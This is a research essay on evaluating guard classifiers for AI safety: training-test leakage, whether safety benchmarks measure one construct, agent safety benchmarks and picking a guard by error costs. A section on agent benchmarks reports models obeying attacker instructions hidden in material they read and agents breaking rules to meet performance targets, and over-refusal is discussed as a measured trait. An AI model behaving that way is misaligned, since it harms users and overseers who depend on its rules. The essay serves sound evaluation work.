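Retraining a guard without the related data is more informative, but it takes more compute. Zheng and colleagues removed 186 of StepGuard's 3,000 initial training examples because their tool descriptions closely resembled those in the benchmarks. Accuracy rose by about three points on three of the four benchmarks and fell by about two on the fourth, while average F1 barely changed, from 80.9 to 81.1. They conclude that tool overlap is unlikely to explain the guard's performance. That seems right, although they don't measure how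 much scores vary between training runs.

Choi and colleagues removed much more training data when they retrained ExpGuard without its 27,887 human-written examples. These came from Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Average F1 on public benchmarks fell from 85.7 to 81.3 for prompts and from 78.5 to 73.9 for replies. On ExpGuard's own test, which comes from a different process, prompt F1 went from 93.3 to 93.4.

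Source overlap could explain this result, since Aegis 2.0 is also one of the public benchmarks and another, BeaverTails, draws on HH-RLHF. But the cut removed about half of the training data, so a shortage of general examples could have had the same effect. Scores for each benchmark would help separate the two explanations, but Choi and colleagues report only averages for this experiment.

### The same sources on both sides

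ExpGuard's data overlaps so much with BeaverTails because the two are linked through HH-RLHF. That link also extends to the SafeRLHF test set, which uses the same pool of prompts as BeaverTails. An average that includes both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF therefore counts closely related material twice.

BeaverDam and HarmBench-Mistral illustrate the possible advantage. The BeaverTails team trained and released BeaverDam, using the BeaverTails collection, and the HarmBench team released HarmBench-Mistral, a classifier. The table gives F1 scores on replies, taken from the comparison by Choi and colleagues, with ranks among 12 guards in brackets.

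| Guard | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 (1) | 72.1 (1) | 58.4 (10) |
| WildGuard | 84.1 (3) | 64.2 (3) | 86.3 (2) |
| ExpGuard | 81.8 (4) | 64.1 (4) | 85.5 (3) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 75.1 (5) | 52.6 (8) | 86.8 (1) |

BeaverDam drops from first place to tenth when the test comes from another team. Overlap between training and test texts is unlikely to explain the drop, since BeaverTails has separate training and test sets. BeaverDam probably learned how BeaverTails's labellers define harm. If so, it is hard to separate the effect of source overlap from that of the choice of policy.

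The evidence from WildGuard and ExpGuard is more mixed. WildGuard's training data comes from WildGuardMix, which also contains WildGuardTest, and ExpGuard's includes prompts from Aegis 2.0.

| Guard | WildGuardTest prompts | Aegis 2.0 prompts | WildGuardTest replies | Aegis 2.0 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| ExpGuard | 86.1 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 82.7 |

Training on data from the same source as a test can help a guard, but it doesn't guarantee a win. On the test related to its own training data, each guard wins on prompts but loses on replies. ExpGuard's loss on Aegis replies is less surprising, because Choi and colleagues generated new replies for its training data. WildGuard, however, trained on replies from WildGuardMix and still trails ExpGuard on WildGuardTest replies.

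A less obvious link may affect HERALD, a jailbreak detector that Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) present in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. It reads a chat model's internal activity instead of running a separate guard. They trained it on WildGuardMix and describe its results on other benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, as zero-shot, meaning it had no training on them. On WildJailbreak, with the chat model OLMo2-7B, HERALD has an F1 of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best of four unnamed guards.

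WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they could plausibly share material, though nothing in the experiment establishes that they do. On these two sets, HERALD averages 1.5 points higher than the guard with the best overall results. On the other six benchmarks, it averages 1.7 points lower, mainly because of OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that WildGuardMix may contain too little of the kind of writing found in those two benchmarks.

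Training HERALD on Aegis instead lowered its F1 on HarmBench by 9 to 13 points, depending on the chat model. A smaller training set could explain part of the loss, but HERALD needs little data. With 1,000 examples of each label from WildGuardMix, it came within about three points of its full score on the WildGuardMix test.

### Cleaning the test for one guard

Checking only one guard's training data for test texts can make a ranking less fair. Suppose guards A and B each classify 80% of unfamiliar texts correctly. A has trained on 100 texts from a test of 1,000, B has trained on a different 100, and each classifies all the texts it trained on correctly. Both score 82%. If A's makers find A's 100 texts and remove them from the test, A drops to 80% while B stays at about 82%. Removing B's 100 texts as well brings both guards to 80%.

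HiveTrace's audit is limited because Oblakov and colleagues searched only their own training data for test texts. They mark one rival, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, whose training data comes partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlaps with the test texts, but they don't adjust its scores. It ranks first of 15 guards on Aegis prompts with an F1 of 0.87, and the next four have 0.86, so a gain of 0.01 from leakage would be enough to decide first place.

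Makers can at least disclose such links. In Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, each score can carry a contamination flag if the guard trained on the dataset. The sample entry is for a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset, which has an F1 of 0.91 on deepset's own data. The conditions for comparing two scores don't include the flag, so flagged and unflagged results can still appear in the same group.

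Searching a guard's training data for the test texts is a much better way to tell whether it has seen them than looking for unusually high scores. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a rival detector, protectai-v2, has a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But an easy test could also produce a perfect score. Outsiders often can't search the training data to check, because many makers, including HiveTrace, don't release it.

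### Published and newly written prompts

Researchers who write new test prompts don't need to see the guards' training data. In November 2025, Young compared guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from published collections with their accuracy on 145 prompts he wrote for the study. The table covers the nine guards for which he reports both figures, with ranks in brackets.

| Guard | Published prompts | New prompts |
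|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% (1) | 33.8% (5) |
| WildGuard | 87.1% (2) | 41.5% (4) |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% (3) | 46.9% (3) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% (4) | 27.6% (7) |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% (5) | 24.1% (9) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% (6) | 51.0% (1) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% (7) | 29.7% (6) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% (8) | 49.7% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% (9) | 24.8% (8) |

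The two rankings are almost unrelated (ρ = 0.10). Qwen3Guard-8B loses 57 points, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B loses only 6.5. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the published prompts or adapted too closely to their style. He recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B where new attacks are likely.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful. The mix of published prompts is less clear, because Young's counts for the individual sources add up to 1,545 instead of the stated total of 1,445. The surplus is probably the 100 harmless prompts from the JailbreakBench collection, since his error analysis lists only 100 prompts from that collection. Without them, the published set would have 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, which matches his overall totals.

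On that reading, 38% of the published prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. A guard that let everything through would therefore score 31 points lower in accuracy on the new set, even without leakage. Comparing recall avoids this problem. The estimates below assume that each guard flags the ten harmless new prompts at the same rate as harmless prompts in general. They match Young's accuracy figures for the published prompts to within half a point.

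| Guard | Recall, published | Recall, new | Harmless prompts judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% (1) | 30% (5) | 9% |
| WildGuard | 85% (2) | 38% (4) | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 83% (3) | 44% (3) | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59% (4) | 50% (1) | 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 50% (5) | 49% (2) | 34% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 49% (6) | 19% (9) | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49% (7) | 23% (7) | 6% |
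| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% (8) | 25% (6) | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% (9) | 19% (8) | 3% |

The rank correlation rises from 0.10 to about 0.57, so much of the apparent reordering comes from the different shares of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B loses 26 points of accuracy but only about 3 points of recall. Qwen3Guard, however, has a real loss of about 61 points of recall.

A guard that does poorly on published prompts has little accuracy to lose on new ones, so a small loss doesn't necessarily mean the guard is good. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, catches only 22% of the harmful published prompts. The two guards that do best on the new prompts also make by far the most errors on harmless ones, but those errors barely lower their scores on a test with ten harmless prompts. Across the nine guards, the error rate on harmless prompts has a rank correlation of 0.72 with accuracy on new prompts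 and 0.13 with accuracy on published ones. Llama Guard 3 1B may therefore rank first more because it flags texts readily than because it recognises new attacks. It also leads Granite Guardian 3.2 5B by only about two prompts.

Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's low rank on the published prompts may be partly a fault of the set-up. Young reports in his error analysis that the model let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 25.7% of harmless ones. Its accuracy was only 50% on harmful prompts and 66% on harmless ones, which implies that many answers contained no usable verdict.

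Young acknowledges that leakage is unproven. He didn't search any guard's training data, and he notes that the gap could come from a different kind of prompt, overfitting to familiar styles or real differences in ability. His results also show that publication alone doesn't make prompts easy to catch. Across all the guards, the miss rate was about 46% on a published collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, compared with 8–24% on the categories in JailbreakBench. At least seven of the ten guards got the same 291 prompts wrong, and at least 146 of those were already public, since only 145 prompts in the test were new.

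These averages can't rule out leakage in Qwen3Guard, which did far better than most guards on the published prompts. Testing it on new prompts that follow JailbreakBench's recipe, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, could help settle this. The first Llama Guard would be a useful control because it came out in 2023, before JailbreakBench. If both guards' scores fell by about the same amount, the likelier cause would be that the new prompts are harder. A much larger drop for Qwen3Guard would point to leakage or to training on similar prompts.

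## Whether safety benchmarks measure one thing

Two benchmarks with careful labels and no leaked texts could still rank guard models differently, because they may measure different abilities. A single correlation between their scores can't show whether they do, because it also depends on whether the tests share a format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating the two influences by measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

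### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske called their table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" here means the same as construct). Suppose a laboratory runs many guards on four benchmarks. Two measure how well a guard detects dangerous requests, and two measure how well it detects abuse. For each construct, researchers wrote the texts of one benchmark and took the texts of the other from chat logs. The invented correlations are:

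| | Danger, written | Abuse, written | Danger, logged | Abuse, logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, written | (0.90) | | | |
| Abuse, written | 0.40 | (0.85) | | |
| Danger, logged | 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.88) | |
| Abuse, logged | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.86) |

The figures in brackets are the benchmarks' reliabilities, which should be the highest in the table. The other six figures fall into three blocks.

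| Correlations | Construct | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.60 | Same | Different |
| 0.40 and 0.35 | Different | Same |
| 0.20 and 0.15 | Different | Different |

Convergent validity requires the correlations between benchmarks of the same construct, 0.65 and 0.60, to be well above zero. Discriminant validity requires them to be higher than the other four correlations, which they are. Benchmarks of different constructs correlate about 0.20 higher if their texts come from the same kind of source, so there is a modest method effect. If these same-source correlations were 0.80 and 0.75 instead of 0.40 and 0.35, a guard's rank would depend more on where the texts came from than on the kind of harm, and the benchmarks' names would be misleading.

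Noise lowers all six correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise. For the two danger benchmarks, this gives 0.65 / √(0.90 × 0.88) = 0.73.

Published guard benchmarks don't form a grid like this because they don't vary construct and method separately. Among the seven guards in HiveTrace's comparison, similar tests agreed more than dissimilar ones, but we can't tell whether that was because they shared a construct or a method.

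### Fifty-three models on 48 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 general-purpose language models, with up to 685 billion parameters, on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They sampled 1,000 items from any benchmark that had more than that.

They then grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure. The capability groups are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety groups are refusal, over-refusal, bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and "safety detection", which means judging whether a text is harmful.

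The analysis left out eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier large comparison, apparently because of answer formats. For example, bAbI required one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked the remaining 48 models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't. The average correlation within a group was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were near or below zero. The difference between capability and safety was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

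The capability benchmarks have good convergent validity but poor discriminant validity. On average, two reasoning benchmarks agree with each other no more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark. A general ability that helps with almost every task would produce this pattern, so the high agreement doesn't show that the reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning in particular.

Some safety benchmarks seem to measure the same general ability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

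The safety detection group is the closest to what a guard model does. The paper's appendix lists only three benchmarks in it: the first version of Aegis, Civil Comments (online comments labelled for toxicity) and the judgement task of SG-Bench. Three benchmarks give only three pairwise correlations, so their wide spread is weak evidence.

The three benchmarks also differ in ways that would make their rankings disagree even if every model were equally good at spotting harm. Civil Comments counts rude and disrespectful remarks as toxic, which is a broader policy than most guards follow. It is scored by accuracy, and about 89% of its comments are non-toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 89%. Aegis is scored by F1, which would give such a model a much lower score.

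### One ability or two

Rankings reduce each model's results on a benchmark to one number. Desai and colleagues also analysed the answers to individual items on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. In the simplest version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

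where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest, first giving each guard model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by AUC (also called AUROC), which here shows how well the predicted chances rank right answers above wrong ones. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

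| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones. A single ability score would fall somewhere in between and predict both kinds of item badly, while two scores would fit both. All the gains in the table are small, partly because much of the prediction comes from the items' difficulties, whether one score is used or two. The over-refusal benchmarks agree with one another as much as capability benchmarks do, so agreement isn't low for every safety concept.

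The published confidence intervals are very narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for pairs with the same safety concept), but they come from resampling items, so they don't show how much the result would change with other models.

The gain of 0.062 doesn't prove that refusal and over-refusal are two separate traits. In this statistical model, higher ability always raises the chance of success on both benchmarks, so the model can't represent a single trait, such as caution, that helps on one and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues point out this limitation, and they reversed the answers on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability tests. They describe no such reversal for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Scores on these two kinds of benchmark have an average correlation of −0.42, and differences in caution would produce a negative correlation.

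Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations among many tests. Two tests can share a factor even if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of around −0.7 with the hard part of OR-Bench, which rewards answering harmless requests. All three fit on one factor, which the researchers call refusal strictness, and OR-Bench scores tend to fall as strictness rises.

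Across all eight benchmarks, though, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, compared with 69% for two factors and 77% for three. The researchers are confident that there are at least two factors but less sure of the third.

### Agreement that comes from the scoring

The clearest method effect in Desai and colleagues' results is among the bias benchmarks. Several give separate scores for gender and race, which makes the kind of grid Campbell and Fiske wanted. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, BBQ's gender score should match another benchmark's gender score better than it matches BBQ's race score. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different groups than between scores from different benchmarks for the same group.

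The researchers also asked whether a shared scoring format predicts agreement better than a shared concept. They sorted the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that an AI judge scores. For every pair of benchmarks, they recorded the correlation between the rankings and whether the two shared a concept, a format or both. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

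An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because it assumes the pairs are independent, and one odd benchmark affects every pair it belongs to. The partial Mantel test shuffles whole benchmarks rather than single pairs, repeats the regression on many shuffled versions of the data, and counts how often they give an effect as large as the real one. Both effects were significant (p < 0.0001 for format and p = 0.003 for concept).

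When the researchers reduced format to a choice between an AI judge and everything else, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. This does not clearly show that scoring matters more than content, because format and content largely coincide in these data. No reasoning or comprehension benchmark uses an AI judge, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks do. For a pair of benchmarks, sharing a format is therefore nearly the same as both testing refusal or both testing capability. Reasoning and comprehension tests would be expected to correlate anyway, so the format coefficient may reflect agreement that comes from general ability.

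The exception is SG-Bench's multiple-choice task, which is meant to measure refusal but ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. One benchmark is relevant but weak evidence for a general rule.

The main results held when the team rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B as the AI judge instead of Qwen3-30B. Some other benchmarks used a guard model as the judge. WildGuard scored the replies to its own test set, and the first Llama Guard scored SG-Bench's jailbreak task. If these guards tend to miss different kinds of harm, the rankings of the chat models will differ too.

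The factors found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could also partly reflect scoring, because they line up with the scorers.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench (hard part) | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier or text-similarity model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

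Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet Do-Not-Answer is grouped with a test of truthfulness and AdvBench falls outside the refusal factor. Shared scoring would explain both results, though other explanations are possible. Running one judge over all the replies and repeating the analysis would help show whether scoring is the cause. The researchers say that the factor names summarize statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

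*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and found one dominant factor across kinds of harm. It concluded that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. But items from one benchmark also share a format, so they are likely to look more unified than items from several benchmarks.

### What a matching study of guards would need

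The most important limit on these findings is that they concern general language models, not guards. None of the 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study is a guard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included one guard, Llama Guard 4, but tested it as a chat model.

A chat model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply, so its refusals depend on what its makers trained it to do as well as on what it can detect. A guard only has to classify, so guard benchmarks might agree with each other more than refusal benchmarks do. Or they might agree less, because guards differ less in general ability than a set of models ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

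A study of guards would need at least two constructs, such as dangerous requests and abuse, with at least two kinds of text for each. All the texts should be labeled under one scheme. GuardZoo does this and would be a good starting point. No guard, or tool trained on similar data, should help produce the labels, because that could create agreement, a problem known as criterion contamination.

Even a large panel of guards, chosen without regard to their scores, gives only a rough estimate of how strongly two benchmarks correlate. If the correlation is 0.5 across 35 guards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.71. With 53 guards, it runs from about 0.27 to 0.68. Both intervals assume that the guards are independent, but guards from the same family are not, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models.

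The study should also separate how well a guard tells harmful texts from harmless ones from how readily it flags them. Suppose ten guards rank texts equally well but have different thresholds. Those with the lowest thresholds will score best on every test of recall and worst on every test of over-blocking. The correlations would suggest two opposed constructs, although the guards differ only in threshold. Reporting AUROC alongside recall and the false-positive rate would reveal this. Publishing each guard's score for each text would let others test again whether the benchmarks measure one ability or two, preferably with a statistical model in which the same trait can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others.

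### Twelve models on four tests of agents

The argument that there are several separate kinds of safety also draws on tests of AI agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 general models on AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, and three other benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives unsafe results for four of the models, so lower is better.

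| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 ranked last on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but first on AgentDojo. Kendall's W across the four benchmarks was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give an average W of 0.25, so the rankings show no sign of agreement. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent dimensions of safety.

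The evidence for that is weaker than the low W suggests. W covers only the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those tie at zero on InjecAgent. One of 50 attacks succeeded against the eleventh, Grok 4.20. InjecAgent therefore hardly separates the models, so the usual correction for ties matters. Recalculating W from the published scores with that correction gives about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67, which still shows no agreement.

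A low W can also occur when some benchmarks tend to rank models in opposite orders, not just when their rankings are unrelated. Across the same 11 models, the published scores give a ρ of about +0.3 between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and about −0.6 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. The negative correlation could be chance, since it was no longer significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

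AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to hidden instructions, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in to every attack on AgentDojo and to none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo result reflects a real weakness of capable models that follow every instruction they see. Alternatively, the attacks may differ in strength, or one of the tests may have a scoring fault. Saying that the two tests measure separate dimensions of safety doesn't explain the gap, because they have the same purpose.

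In their audit of agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues took more care over which tests should agree. They gave seven AI models a neutral description of each benchmark, without any results, and asked whether the benchmark measured blocking harm or recognising risk. All seven classified AgentHarm as blocking harm and R-Judge as recognising risk, and six classified InjecAgent as recognising risk. The correlations matched this grouping, as InjecAgent correlated at +0.30 with R-Judge and −0.33 with AgentHarm. Neither correlation is precise, because each is based on only about 20 models, and the researchers had already seen results when they wrote the two definitions. They make no claim about underlying factors.

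### Poor tests or several kinds of safety

Low agreement between safety benchmarks may mean that the tests are poor or that "safety" covers several separate properties. Which interpretation is right depends partly on what kind of construct safety is.

Thermometers in the same room should agree, because one temperature causes all their readings. If one differs from the rest, it is probably broken. Psychologists call a construct reflective when it causes all its measurements in this way.

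Desai and colleagues give the APGAR score, which hospitals use to check newborn babies, as an example of a composite, a measure whose parts need not correlate. A doctor or nurse gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. A baby might get 2 points for heart rate and 0 for breathing without either measurement being faulty. The total is useful because each part matters to the baby's health.

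Guard safety could also be a composite of several abilities. An operator may want a guard to catch requests for weapons, recognise harassment and let a nurse ask about overdoses. A guard that does one of these well may do the others badly. If so, removing a benchmark because it disagrees with the rest would leave something the operator cares about unmeasured.

Correlations between benchmarks can't justify the choice of which ones to combine into a composite score or how to weight them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench, and found that 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the average's ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench score so that all three benchmarks rewarded strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is more coherent, but it measures strictness, so a model that refused every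 request would rank first. The original average is harder to estimate from a few items, but it at least penalizes that model for refusing harmless requests.

Even if safety is a composite of several things, two benchmarks that test the same kind of request under the same policy should rank guard models similarly. Researchers need to name the parts of refusal before they see the correlations, because otherwise they could explain any disagreement by dividing refusal into smaller parts.

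If benchmarks disagree because of how they score replies, running one scorer over the same replies should bring the rankings closer together. If they disagree because the tests are noisy, a fresh sample of texts should change a test's ranking. If safety has separate parts, tests of the same part should agree across formats and kinds of text, and should agree better than tests of different parts.

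Results from live services would be stronger evidence. Human reviewers could check a random sample of a service's traffic and record the dangerous requests and abusive messages each guard missed. If catching dangerous requests and catching abuse are separate abilities, a benchmark for each should predict misses of its own kind better than misses of the other kind. If neither benchmark predicts either kind of miss, the benchmarks are poor, at least for that service.

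Training experiments could test the same idea. If it is right, adding examples of dangerous requests to a guard's training data should improve its results on every benchmark of such requests, whatever the format, and leave its results on abuse roughly unchanged. The added examples should come from different sources than the benchmarks, because source overlap made ExpGuard's retraining hard to interpret.

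## Choosing a guard for a given service

An operator needs to know which guard's errors do the least damage on its own traffic, and it can measure that directly without settling how many kinds of safety there are. For example, a hypothetical company runs an English-language chat app for adults. Users send 200,000 messages a day, and about 1% of them are harmful by the company's own rules. The company wants a guard to screen every message before the main model answers.

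### Writing the policy and weighing the errors

The team starts with a written policy, because without one nobody can say whether a verdict is wrong. The app refuses help with weapons, fraud and self-harm, and blocks threats against real people. It allows swearing, violent fiction and questions about medicine doses. The team adds a few borderline messages under each rule, with the verdict it wants for each message. Two people then label the same 100 messages separately, and the team rewrites any rule the two read differently. A guard that takes a policy at run time can use these rules directly, while any other guard has a built-in policy.

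Next, the team decides how bad each kind of error is. If p is the share of harmful messages, t a guard's recall and f its false-positive rate, the expected cost per message is

cost = (cost of a miss) × p(1 − t) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − p)f

Guards A and B from the prevalence example have recalls of 0.95 and 0.75 and false-positive rates of 0.10 and 0.02. In 10,000 messages they make these errors:

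| | A misses | B misses | A's false alarms | B's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% harmful | 35 | 175 | 930 | 186 |
| 1% harmful | 5 | 25 | 990 | 198 |

At 7%, choosing A avoids 140 misses and adds 744 false alarms. A is therefore cheaper only if a miss costs more than 744/140, or about 5.3 times as much as a false alarm. At 1%, A avoids 20 misses and adds 792 false alarms, so the figure is about 40. In general, the break-even ratio is

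(1 − p)/p × (f_A − f_B)/(t_A − t_B)

The team only has to decide whether a missed threat is worse than 40 false alarms, not what a miss costs in money. The answer depends on what the app does with a flagged message, since wrongly asking a user to rephrase does much less harm than wrongly closing their account. Artificial Analysis recommends a permissive guard for consumer chat and a restrictive one for clinical tools and child safety. Our team settles on a ratio of 20, which means it considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms. A single ratio is a simplification, because a missed request about self-harm is worse than a missed insult, but the team can give each category its own ratio and add up the results.

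### What published scores are good for

Public benchmarks can narrow a list of thirty guards to three or four by showing which ones are weak in the app's language, too slow, or prone to blocking harmless messages. They are a poor basis for the final choice, even when the testers have no commercial interest in the results.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guard vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They kept recall, false-positive rate, latency and price separate because the right balance depends on the service. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode had the highest recall on prompts, 94.9%, and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter version, with "controversial" also counted as unsafe, flagged 46% of the harmless web sentences in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. The difference in model size probably explains little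 of that gap. *BELLS-O* left out borderline texts, while many of the web sentences were close to the cut-off between safe and unsafe. A chat app will probably see more borderline messages than *BELLS-O* included, but fewer than the web sentences did.

Anyone comparing scores from different publications also has to check that the scores share the same dataset version, label mapping, measure, threshold rule and harness. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* lists these conditions, and the score registry in Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a software library that runs many guards through one interface, enforces them. The registry shows a missing score as a dash, not zero, and marks scores on data that the guard trained on.

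The registry's entry for WildGuard shows where these rules help and where they fall short. WildGuard has an F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix, which has the contamination mark, and 0.816 on OpenAI Moderation, which doesn't. But two other teams measured about 0.73 on OpenAI Moderation, and the entry lists the dataset version as "unspecified", so a reader can't tell whether the texts were the same. The two over-blocking results differ even more, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% on XSTest and 78.9% on OR-Bench. The exact OR-Bench figure, 0.789474, matches 15 false alarms in 19 prompts, so the sample may have been tiny. Through this library, WildGuard also returns verdicts without scores, so a team can't adjust its threshold.

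### Labelling a sample with extra harmful messages

The team now needs labelled messages from the app itself. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need 40,000 messages to include 400 harmful ones. The team can label fewer messages by looking where harmful ones are common, such as in user reports and among messages that a shortlisted guard flags, and then correcting for the non-random sampling.

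The correction weights each labelled message by the number of messages it represents. Suppose the team sorts 100,000 messages by whether any shortlisted guard flags them.

| | At least one guard flags | No guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8,000 | 92,000 |
| Labelled, chosen at random | 800 | 920 |
| Harmful among those labelled | 80 | 2 |
| Weight | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated harmful messages | 800 | 200 |

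A guard that catches 72 of the 82 harmful messages seems to have a recall of 88%. After weighting, it catches 720 of an estimated 1,000, or 72%. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on the two harmful messages that every guard missed. Finding two in 920 is consistent with about 20 to 720 harmful messages among the 92,000, so the guard's recall could be anywhere from 47% to 87%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between the guards, since all of them miss those messages.

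The correction is easier if all harmful messages had the same chance as each other of entering the sample, and so did all harmless messages. The team can then calculate recall and the false-positive rate as usual and put the traffic's own p, which must come from a purely random sample, into the cost formula. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), on evaluating medical classifiers, also separates prevalence in the test data, prevalence in use and the relative cost of errors.

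From here on, we assume the team has such a sample, with 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless messages. The team splits each group in half at random, keeping messages from the same user together so that near copies don't end up in both halves.

### Setting the thresholds on one half

If a guard's scores were true probabilities, the team could work out the threshold without any data. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a message with score s is the better choice when 20s is greater than 1 − s, which means when s is above 1/21, or about 0.05. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the general rule for a calibrated classifier when prevalence doesn't change. Most guards aren't calibrated, and prevalence changes between a benchmark and live traffic.

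So for each guard, the team tries many thresholds on the first half of the sample and keeps the one with the lowest expected cost at p = 0.01. It chooses between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes in the same way. It then tests these choices on the second half, because choosing and testing a threshold on the same messages would make guards with finely graded scores look better than they are. Those guards have more possible thresholds, so there are more chances that one fits the sample by luck.

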